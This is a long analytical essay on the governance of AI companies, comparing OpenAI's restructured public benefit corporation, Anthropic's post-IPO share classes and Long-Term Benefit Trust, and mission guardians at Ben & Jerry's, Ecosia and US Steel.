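Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to enforce OpenAI's charitable promises. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit's purpose for private gain, and Microsoft of helping them. A group of former employees filed a brief urging the court to take the limits of the nonprofit form seriously. Donors generally cannot sue over how a charity uses their gifts, so it was unusual for the case to reach a jury.

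On May 18, 2026, the jury ruled against Musk. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he had sought $150 billion. The verdict removed the most serious private challenge to the restructuring, but OpenAI is still bound by its conditions with the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. California can take a dispute over its agreement to the San Francisco Superior Court.

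### Does the new form protect profit or the mission?

Delaware wrote its PBC statute for businesses that begin with a duty to make money and add a public purpose. *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (Goldblatt, 2026) argues that OpenAI used the form in the opposite direction, because it began with a mission. In an ordinary business, the statute protects directors who sacrifice some profit for the public benefit, but at OpenAI the same protection now covers directors who sacrifice some of the mission for profit.

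In 2019, OpenAI's investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Directors of a public benefit corporation have no such overriding duty unless the charter adds one, as Not For Private Gain warned before the restructuring. Goldblatt adds that the rules exempting directors from damages cover the decisions that most need policing, and that a mission as broad as benefiting humanity gives a court no standard for judging how directors balance it against profit.

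OpenAI's charter does add an overriding duty on safety and security, and the Foundation still appoints the board. Goldblatt's argument is therefore weaker for decisions to release a model, where directors cannot consider profit, and much stronger for pricing, lobbying and partnerships, where they can. A license could be treated either way. Only the mission counts if OpenAI classifies the license as a safety matter, but if it classifies it as a commercial contract, the directors can cite stockholders' interests and the law will protect them. OpenAI has not published how it decides between the two.

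Defenders can also point to the Foundation's resources. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, and it had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. It had hired Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, to lead its work on making society more resilient to AI. The Foundation can offer some researchers a workplace still bound by the mission, but not a frontier lab. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was "not a research organization" and described it as a grantmaker.

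Goldblatt doubts that better rules would solve the deeper problem, because steady commercial pressure may never produce an event that requires approval. He contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which resisted the Defense Department's demands in February 2026 even though he considers its structure weaker. He attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader, but the two companies also have different views on military work, and one comparison can't show which explanation is right. It is easier to accept his more modest conclusion that structure can make a failure visible and give it consequences, even if it can't prevent one. Kolter's committee can do that for a model release, but nobody has a comparable duty to report on departures.

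### Plans to go public

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman ruled out going public in 2026 but gave a different reason, that safety and alignment still needed work, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). The two reasons are compatible, so the safety explanation doesn't rule out that Altman was also waiting for a higher valuation.

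OpenAI's IPO is now likely in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The company is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

After a listing, the Foundation would keep its powers for as long as it holds its Class N stock, which only its board can decide to give up. New investors might still press for changes, and if they paid less for shares because of the Foundation's control, the Foundation's stake would lose value too.

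Going public would also give employees less financial reason to defend a particular chief executive, and less to lose by leaving. In 2023 they depended on the company to arrange a sale of their shares, and Altman's dismissal put that sale at risk. Once the shares trade publicly and any initial restrictions on selling expire, employees could sell the shares they have already earned, whoever runs OpenAI.

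## Anthropic's trust, founder share and employee vote

Anthropic went public while OpenAI was still waiting to do so. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Investors paid $83 a share in the offering, and the stock opened 34% above that price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), but it fell to $88.91 by the next day's close (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

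Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the company's PBC status might lead some investors to discount the stock. The sale succeeded despite any such discount. The buyers also accepted very little say in the company. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that public stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

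### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement lists five classes of company stock. In the table, "general matters" are those that stockholders vote on together, such as a merger.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total | Yes |
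| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as class A |

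The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the general vote fills the other three. Since the F share outweighs all the class A shares combined, the founders and the trust together choose the whole board. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may not be able to seat a majority on its own.

The founders' company, the Founder LLC, has seven members: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic says it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The members decide by majority how to vote the F share. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes split in the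 same proportions as the class A votes, so the other stockholders decide the outcome.

Shares with extra votes are common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Usually a founder's extra votes are attached to valuable shares, so a founder who sells the shares gives up the votes. Anthropic separated the extra votes from the valuable shares. Each co-founder owns about 240 million class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them, but could give away 98% and still take part in directing the F share.

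Anthropic's largest business partners, Amazon and Google, hold class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. By Zinner's account, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%. Class N shares generally convert to class A if their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon could therefore sell its stake to investors who would have votes, but they would still share the 49.9%.

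### Who can end the trust's powers

Most fundamental changes need the approval of both the trust's directors and the founders. The board must approve any merger, sale of substantially all the assets or charter amendment, and the trust's appointees can refuse. The change then needs a majority of the general vote, which the founders hold. Delaware law also gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would adversely change its special rights, so the founders could not eliminate the T share by amendment without its holder's consent.

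The kill switch bypasses these protections because it doesn't require the trustees' consent. In 2023 Anthropic said that the supermajority needed to use it would rise as the trust gained board seats, because both experience with the design and the stakes would grow. The announcement gave no percentages.

The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, shortly before the public filing, did not contain the switch. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found only a procedure for converting the T share into ordinary stock, which required the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes. He or she concluded that any power to override the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The charter also referred to a voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed, and loops noted that it might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways.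 Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

The public offering changed who could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees to do so together. On that reading, the class E shares would matter because they give employees a share in that power, even though they carry no claim on profits and no vote on ordinary business.

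The F share makes it harder for outside investors to remove the trustees. Suppose, for illustration, that ending the trust took two-thirds of the general vote. All the class A holders together would have only 49.9%, which would not be enough. The founders own roughly a tenth of the company but about a seventh of the class A stock, because so much of the rest is nonvoting. Their class A shares would therefore give them about 7% of the vote on top of the F share's 50.1%, for a total of about 57%. They would still need other holders' votes to end the trust, but nobody could reach two-thirds without them.

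Fried and Reiter described the kill switch at a company whose investors might one day use it. The headline on Gioino's article, which quotes Fried, warned of "a safety mission Wall Street can veto". The F share largely removes that risk for as long as it lasts. It does not protect against a threat from inside the company, like the one OpenAI's directors faced in November 2023. Anthropic's trust also has no outside protector like the two attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit.

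If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could vote to override the trust if its four directors dismissed Dario Amodei and most of the staff objected. They would not have to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff had to. Amodei himself might still have a vote. A Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), reports that members leave the Founder LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause", which might not cover a chief executive dismissed only because the board had lost confidence in him.

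A vote inside the company is much less destructive than a walkout, and it keeps the researchers and the model weights under the same charter. Employees who care about the mission could also refuse to help founders who wanted to abolish the trust for bad reasons. But the arrangement makes the trustees' boldest decision depend on the consent of the people it would upset most.

### How long the trust took to appoint a majority

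Under the original plan, the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic said in September 2023 that the trust would choose a majority of the board within four years.

The trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, to Anthropic's board in 2024, Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, in February 2026. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board and that the trust's appointees now made up a majority. That was almost 31 months after the trust's introduction and well before the deadline. The business ethics professor Ewan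 Kingston answers "Kinda" when asked whether the trust really elects a majority.

The majority lasted barely a month. Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, two of them the Amodeis. As loops explains, the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force, so Dario Amodei's side would have won any vote that split the board along these lines. The trustees had not filled the seat by October 7, when loops urged them to.

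No vote is known to have split this way, so the vacancy may have made no practical difference. But it shows that the right to elect a majority gives the trust less control than having one. The trust left that right unused for those five months, in a year when Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon and preparing to go public.

### Who the trustees are

Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, another trustee, heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The trust's fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

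Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. A majority of them chooses new trustees after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, so investors have no part in the choice. But a trustee who disagrees with the others needs their support to stay beyond the year.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Rivals are usually the ones who hire key people away, but here the company hired one of its own trustees, who had been helping to choose the people who supervise its management. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced what he did as a trustee. But if trustees can expect such offers, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the executives.

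In response to doubts about the trustees' independence, Anthropic says they have no financial stake in the company and answer to neither management nor investors. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest while someone is a trustee, but it does not address what they may do afterward.

Doubts about the trust's expertise are harder to answer. The registration statement says the trust should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks it still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership supports his view. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known AI safety researchers, was an original trustee but left in 2024 for a government post. None of the four present trustees, and none of the three directors the trust had in place in October, has made a career in AI safety.

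Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, defended the choice of Stubbs by pointing to his record of following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology. The case for generalists is partly reasonable, because trustees choose directors and do not evaluate models. According to Popular AI, the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. But the trustees still need to know when a director is accepting a weak safety argument, and without a specialist among them, they would probably have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to tell them.

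### When too few founders remain

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who gets to say no when the company's mission and its commercial interests conflict. The answer depends on what is leaving the company.

Lichtenberg reports that the F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so five would have to leave. That is plausible over a decade or two, and the seven have already left one lab together. But Reuters reports that the countdown begins when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain. If departing founders can pass on their places, the share could outlast all seven, and control would belong to people neither investors nor the trust had chosen.

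During the 90 days, the one or two remaining members could hold a lot of power. Unless the transition rules prevent it, two founders who agreed could cast 50.1% of the general vote. If they disagreed, that 50.1% would follow the class A votes.

After the lapse, the class A holders would control the general vote and elect three directors, while the trust would still elect four. Lichtenberg says the trust's share has no expiration date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That is right about the board, though it would be a sharp change for trustees who have so far shared control with founders they seem to agree with. Public investors could then vote down a merger or an asset sale, which they cannot do while the founders are in charge, but they could not force one through against the trust's directors.

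What happens to the kill switch matters more. If overriding the trust still required the votes of an F share that no longer existed, the trust would become almost impossible to remove. If the class A holders took over the founders' role in the override, Fried and Reiter's original worry would apply again, and investors who wanted to remove the trust would need only the agreement of the employees, many of whom would also be stockholders.

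Nobody can stop a founder from resigning. The trust's directors could offer founders reasons to stay, and the founders could name successors if the rules allow it. A listed company must publicly report the exit of a director or of certain top officers within four business days, but a founder who led a research team without holding one of those offices could leave without such a report.

### When the researchers leave for a rival

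If half of Anthropic's research staff accepted offers from one competitor within a month, none of the five classes of stock would have a vote on the departures. The trust has a right to advance notice of certain company actions, but this does not cover resignations, which are actions by employees. Stock market rules would not require the company to immediately report the loss of researchers who were not top officers. Investors would certainly learn of a loss on this scale anyway, and the share price would probably fall before the trustees could meet.

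The people who stayed would immediately gain bargaining power, since the company would need them more. The class E vote might also shift. Anthropic issues those shares to employees, so if people who leave must give them up, the remaining staff would hold all the employ
votes on the trust's future. A walkout over safety could then remove the voters most likely to defend the trust.

Like OpenAI's Foundation, the trust could respond only through its directors, who could replace the chief executive or change the policy that had driven people away. If the researchers had left only because the rival offered more money, the trustees would have nothing to offer them.

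Anthropic's contractual commitments make a walkout more dangerous than its bank balance suggests. Zinner puts them at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30. Anthropic would still owe this money if its researchers left. In the bargaining example, a company keeps more of the surplus if it would be worth more without its staff, and fixed debts to suppliers reduce that value. But the offering left Anthropic with about $117 billion in new money. The same contracts also give it machines that a departing team would have to find elsewhere, so only a rival with spare capacity could make the threat to leave credible.

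Anthropic acknowledges in its registration statement how much depends on particular people. It calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in a passage Reuters quotes, and counts its culture among its main advantages. Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. If that succeeds, Anthropic will depend less on its researchers, and its charter will govern more of what the company does depend on.

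Going public has made the staff's shares easy to sell. In *SEC Form 4*, Anthropic's finance chief, Rao (2026), reported that on November 27, eight days after the listing, he exercised options on 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold the shares at $90 to $92, for about $75 million. He still held options on more than 11 million shares, so he had a strong reason to stay, but a researcher who has already earned and sold most of her stock has less to lose by leaving.

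### When the board licenses the models to a cloud partner

The trust has the most control over licensing, because the company itself decides whether to grant a license. For example, Anthropic's board could consider giving Google or Amazon a broad, nonexclusive license to the company's model weights and training methods in return for computing capacity.

Class N shares have no vote, so neither partner could use its shares to push the license through. Their influence would come from contracts. Zinner explains that suppliers' agreements govern when Anthropic can draw financing, which deliveries release payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Google had promised another $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and met half of that by buying $10 billion in stock at the offering. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.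 Anthropic also needs money much less urgently than before the offering, though a few years of heavy spending and disappointing revenue could reverse that.

The trustees should hear about the license before it takes effect. According to loops, the September 2026 charter required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Of all the rules in the documents, this one comes closest to addressing the problem of technology leaving the company, but it doesn't give the trustees a veto. The *Wall Street Journal* article in Bilanz says the trust can block important decisions, but it seems to do this through the board, so the trustees would have to persuade their directors to vote no or replace them in time.

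The trust's appointees would need to move quickly, and all four of their seats would have to be filled. With one vacancy, they could tie the vote but not win it. The rule also appears to depend on whether a model is transferred. A license for training methods and internal research, without model weights, might not trigger it, though a partner with enough computing power could do a great deal with that knowledge. A long contract that let the partner run Claude on its own servers, on terms Anthropic could not easily revoke, might not trigger it either if the lawyers did not regard that as a transfer.

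The founders' 50.1% gives them less formal power over a licensing deal than it appears to. Delaware law probably requires no stockholder vote on a nonexclusive license, so the founders would have no chance to vote the F share. The two Amodeis could vote as directors, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would presumably have negotiated the deal. If the license were exclusive and covered substantially all the company's technology, a court might require a stockholder vote, which the founders would decide. Public investors would usually learn of a major agreement outside the ordinary course of business within four business days after it was signed, too late to object.

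Anthropic's trust has better information about a license than OpenAI's foundation does, but fewer ways to stop one. OpenAI's safety committee may be able to halt a transfer of weights on its own, whereas Anthropic's trustees depend on four directors who owe duties to stockholders as well as to the mission. If those directors approved the license after careful study, a PBC's balancing duty would protect them.

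### The Pentagon dispute

The largest sacrifice Anthropic has publicly made for one of its stated limits arose from a dispute with the US Defense Department, a customer with a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic sought assurances that the department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic held to its position, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defense contractors as well as with the department. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately.

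Anthropic and the government have each won a ruling. On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic had asked for a rehearing by October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

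Anthropic had made other sacrifices. Its filing says it chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing capacity for research and safety, and it restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at cybersecurity. But a company can present such choices as good strategy, and neither one brought a threat of punishment like the Pentagon's.

Goldblatt attributes the refusal more to the conviction of Anthropic's leader than to the company's legal form, and several facts support him. No known charter rule required the refusal. In February, the trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the sitting directors, and the F share did not exist. An ordinary corporation could have turned down the same contract by arguing that the work would damage its reputation. OpenAI signed even though a nonprofit appoints its entire board.

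The first argument against Goldblatt is that no investor could replace the chief executive or the board for giving up government business. The largest partners had no votes, preferred stockholders elected only one director, and PBC status gave the directors a lawful reason to accept the loss. Amodei's convictions could guide the company only while he kept his job, and the structure made his job safer. The founders also designed that structure. If the same convictions produced both the charter and the refusal, it makes little sense to treat conviction and structure as competing explanations.

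The staff were a third influence. Many of Anthropic's researchers had joined because of its stated limits, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI publicly supported its position. If Anthropic had given in, it could have lost people it would have struggled to replace. If that risk influenced Amodei, employees' freedom to leave protected the mission in this case. It might do the same wherever researchers care more about a limit than their managers do.

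Leadership probably explains why Anthropic refused, and legal form helps explain why nobody could make it reverse the decision. But investors never seriously tried to make it do so. They valued the company at $965 billion in May, three months into the dispute, and bought its shares eagerly in November. The trust would face a harder test if the founders wanted to drop a limit. The trustees would then have to stop them through directors they had appointed but could keep in office only until the founders and employees voted otherwise.

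Holding the limit also had a narrower effect than the publicity suggested, because while Anthropic kept control over how the Pentagon could use Claude, the Pentagon could buy from a competitor whose models were nearly as good.

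## Ben & Jerry's, golden shares and foundation-owned companies

Companies outside AI had mission guardians long before Anthropic created its trust, and those at Ben & Jerry's lost a dispute over a license. In 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for its progressive politics, in a deal that Just Food valued at $326 million. To win over the founders, Unilever agreed that a board it did not control would protect the company's social mission.

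### The agreement with Unilever

The new board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive it appointed. Independent directors held the other nine. They chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove them only if a majority of them asked. Unilever ran the company's finances and operations.

Ben & Jerry's independent directors had an express veto over licenses, a power that neither OpenAI's foundation nor Anthropic's trust is known to have. Ben & Jerry's *Verified Complaint* (2022) quotes a clause of the merger agreement that let the board stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably found the license inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity". According to a presentation from the investor coalition ICCR (2026), the veto also covered new products, product standards and marketing.

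The veto covered the chief executive's actions but not Unilever's. A separate, generally worded clause barred Unilever from preventing the board from fulfilling its obligations. On the date of the merger agreement, Ben & Jerry's and Unilever (2000) signed a license that let Unilever use the company's trademarks and technology. The employees reported to the chief executive, so the board had no staff of its own to carry out its decisions.

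Any conflicts stayed private for about twenty years. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the company's first factory, in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever dropped the plan when the directors objected. Ronald Soiefer, a Unilever lawyer who worked on the 2000 deal, thought it differed from similar deals because it was permanent, and said Unilever couldn't "run out the clock."

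### How Unilever went around the board

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under license since the late 1980s, and also sold it in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license at the end of 2022, because selling ice cream in occupied territory was inconsistent with its values. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. His staff ran the website, so the directors took their objection to NBC News.

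Fried and Reiter explain that a compromise was difficult because Israeli law forbids a company to sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements. Ben & Jerry's could therefore leave the settlements only by leaving Israel altogether.

Unilever at first said publicly that it recognized the board's right to make such decisions. In April 2022, when Zinger was suing both companies, Unilever told a court that Ben & Jerry's would be harmed if forced to grant a license. The directors had refused to renew Zinger's temporary license, but in June Unilever settled his suit by giving him permanent ownership of the rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territories under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. He did not receive the English trademarks.

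The board sued within a week. The merger agreement said any breach would cause irreparable damage, which a plaintiff normally has to prove to get an injunction. But a federal judge refused one in August 2022 because he found the alleged harm too speculative. The two sides settled that December, so no court decided whether Unilever had broken the agreement. Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them.

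A veto over licenses therefore has to bind everyone who could grant the same rights. An AI lab's guardians would face a similar problem if a parent company, or a cloud partner that already held the model weights, could pass them on without the lab board's approval.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

In November 2024 the board sued Unilever again, alleging that it had blocked statements about Gaza and withheld promised payments. Unilever denied censoring the company. An arbitrator had ruled in March 2024 that Unilever acted reasonably when it rejected two charities chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which it accused of resisting an audit. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned that year in protest over the company's loss of independence.

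Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Unilever still held 19.9% of that company in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026).

Magnum amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving two directors, both linked to the parent company. The 2000 agreement had protected the independent directors against removal, but Magnum maintains that a term limit is not a removal. Soiefer had said that Unilever could not wait out the independent directors, but Magnum, Unilever's successor, used the term limit to do so.

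In August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth (*Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, Claims Journal, 2026). He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments for themselves. When the companies announced the merger, Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. Either that right did not belong to the directors who sued, or the report described it too broadly.

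Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. Ben Cohen, the other founder, told Wells-Spackman (2026) in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that the appointments were improper. In September, Magnum accused Mittal of abusive conduct as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. The directors had rejected earlier allegations against her in a January court filing. Neerman (2026) reports in *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* that by late October the founders were trying to separate the brand from Magnum.

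The foundation now says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding, though Magnum calls that a mischaracterization. But the business is doing well. Brady (2026) reports in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that sales grew by more than 9% in the third quarter and that the brand brings in more than $1 billion across 40 markets. The founders and independent directors could leave without hurting sales because the recipes, factories and brand stayed with the company.

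### Fried and Reiter's case against guardians

Fried and Reiter take this history as a general warning that mission guardians may do too much, because they answer to nobody and nothing rewards them for achieving the mission. This adds to the usual worry that guardians will do too little, giving way whenever investors or staff press them. Guardians who do too much can cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", hurting investors and bringing about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Fried and Reiter's second example is OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman, and they regard Anthropic's kill switch as a sensible precaution.

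Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much good, since rivals without guardians will take up any profitable work that guarded companies abandon. Key engineers might take an abandoned project to another firm or start their own firm. Fried and Reiter expect this possibility to deter OpenAI's present guardians from holding back its research. Their argument depends on competition and on engineers' freedom to leave, so it would hold even if the guardians at Ben & Jerry's had behaved perfectly.

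The evidence for double trouble is thinner. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have combined investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit, and two of them had a crisis. Their count depends on the word "sharply", because other companies have also combined investors with guardians. When Reuters went public in 1984, it issued a special share that let trustees outvote everyone else to protect the independence of its news. *The Economist* also has outside investors, and its trustees must approve the choice of editor. Fried and Reiter could reply that readers of both pay for independence, so mission and profit rarely conflict there. But if they count only companies where a serious fight was likely, it is not surprising that most of them had one.

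**Harm to investors.** Fried and Reiter say Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the Israel announcement. They acknowledge that Unilever released disappointing results in the same period, and the headline of the article they cite for the drop attributes it to rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a larger figure of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, which leaves even more room for other causes. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, after a failed bid for a healthcare business and the arrival of an activist investor. The boycott did cause measurable harm because several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever holdings. New York's fund had held $111 million, less than 0.1% of the company's value.

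The board wanted to end sales in the occupied territories, and Zinger can now continue them permanently. That is a clear defeat, but "the opposite" slightly overstates it, because Ben & Jerry's no longer earns anything from those sales and the board won payments to causes it supported. Fried and Reiter also argue that the Israeli-Palestinian conflict lay outside the company's historical mission, which they describe as covering matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and farming methods. The board's complaint describes a broader history. In 1988 Ben & Jerry's sold a "Peace Pop" whose wrapper criticized military spending, and in 1990 it helped pay for a newspaper advertisement opposing the coming Gulf War.

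The board and its critics disagree about who broke the agreement. The board says its directors sent a fact-finding group to the region, studied the question for years and used a power that Unilever had publicly acknowledged, and that Unilever then reversed itself. Fried and Reiter describe a chair who became increasingly focused on one conflict and used the company to take sides in it. The board's complaint was written to win a lawsuit. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of these disputes, but not which dispute or for which side. The disclosure does not refute his argument, but it is a reason to check his account against the other side's.

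The Ben & Jerry's case may better support the conclusion that the guardians had too little power for the fight they chose. They could refuse to renew the license but could not stop Unilever from giving the licensee something better than a renewal. OpenAI's directors had much broader legal powers and still lost, but to their own staff, who played no comparable part in the Ben & Jerry's dispute.

### Veto shares in steward-owned companies

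In a steward-owned company, the people who run the business hold the votes and cannot sell them for profit. An independent party holds a golden share to keep these rules in place. At the search engine Ecosia, the Purpose Foundation has held that share since 2018, when the founders gave up the right to sell the company or take its profits. The foundation can veto a sale of the company or changes to the principles in its articles.

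The veto covers a sale or a change to the articles, so it does not normally apply to an ordinary license. If Ecosia granted someone exclusive, permanent rights to everything it owned, the foundation could argue that this was effectively a sale. It would have a much weaker argument against a nonexclusive license. The same reasoning applies to a contract that shares source code or technical methods.

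The veto does not cover resignations, and the ban on selling could make them more tempting. In a license-and-hire deal, a founder who cannot sell her company could still receive, as pay from the would-be buyer, much of the money that the articles stop her from collecting as an owner. Staff in a company that nobody can sell also cannot expect a payout from their shares, which would be a serious handicap for an AI lab that competes with Meta or OpenAI for recruits.

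Ecosia has not faced this problem. It gets most of its search results from Microsoft and Google, and people choose it mainly because its profits pay for tree planting and other environmental work. A large technology company would therefore gain little by hiring its engineers.

### What the US government can veto at US Steel

A government's golden share protects a company only while the government is willing to use it. When Britain privatized the carmaker Jaguar in 1984, it kept a share that prevented anyone from buying more than 15% of the company before the end of 1990. In October 1989 ministers gave up that protection, and Ford bought Jaguar.

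The most detailed recent example is American. Japan's Nippon Steel completed its purchase of US Steel in June 2025, after President Biden had blocked the deal on national security grounds and President Trump had agreed to it on conditions. US Steel issued the government a single preferred share that pays no dividend. It gives the government the right to appoint one independent director, and the company needs consent before it can:

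- change its name, move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad;
- reduce, waive or delay the investments that Nippon Steel promised, about $11 billion by 2028;
- move production or jobs outside the United States;
- close or idle its existing American plants before agreed dates, apart from ordinary temporary stoppages;
- make certain decisions about buying competitors or sourcing raw materials abroad.

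The charter gives the power of consent to Trump by name while he is president, and afterward to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

The government soon tested its golden share. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the roughly 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's chief executive that Trump would use his veto, and US Steel dropped the plan. The threat worked because neither the mill nor most of its value could move to another owner while the two sides argued.

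The published terms do not mention licenses. US Steel could probably license a steelmaking process to a foreign company without the government's consent, unless production or jobs moved abroad as a result. The clause on jobs restrains the company from relocating them but does not prevent employees, such as metallurgists, from resigning to work in Japan.

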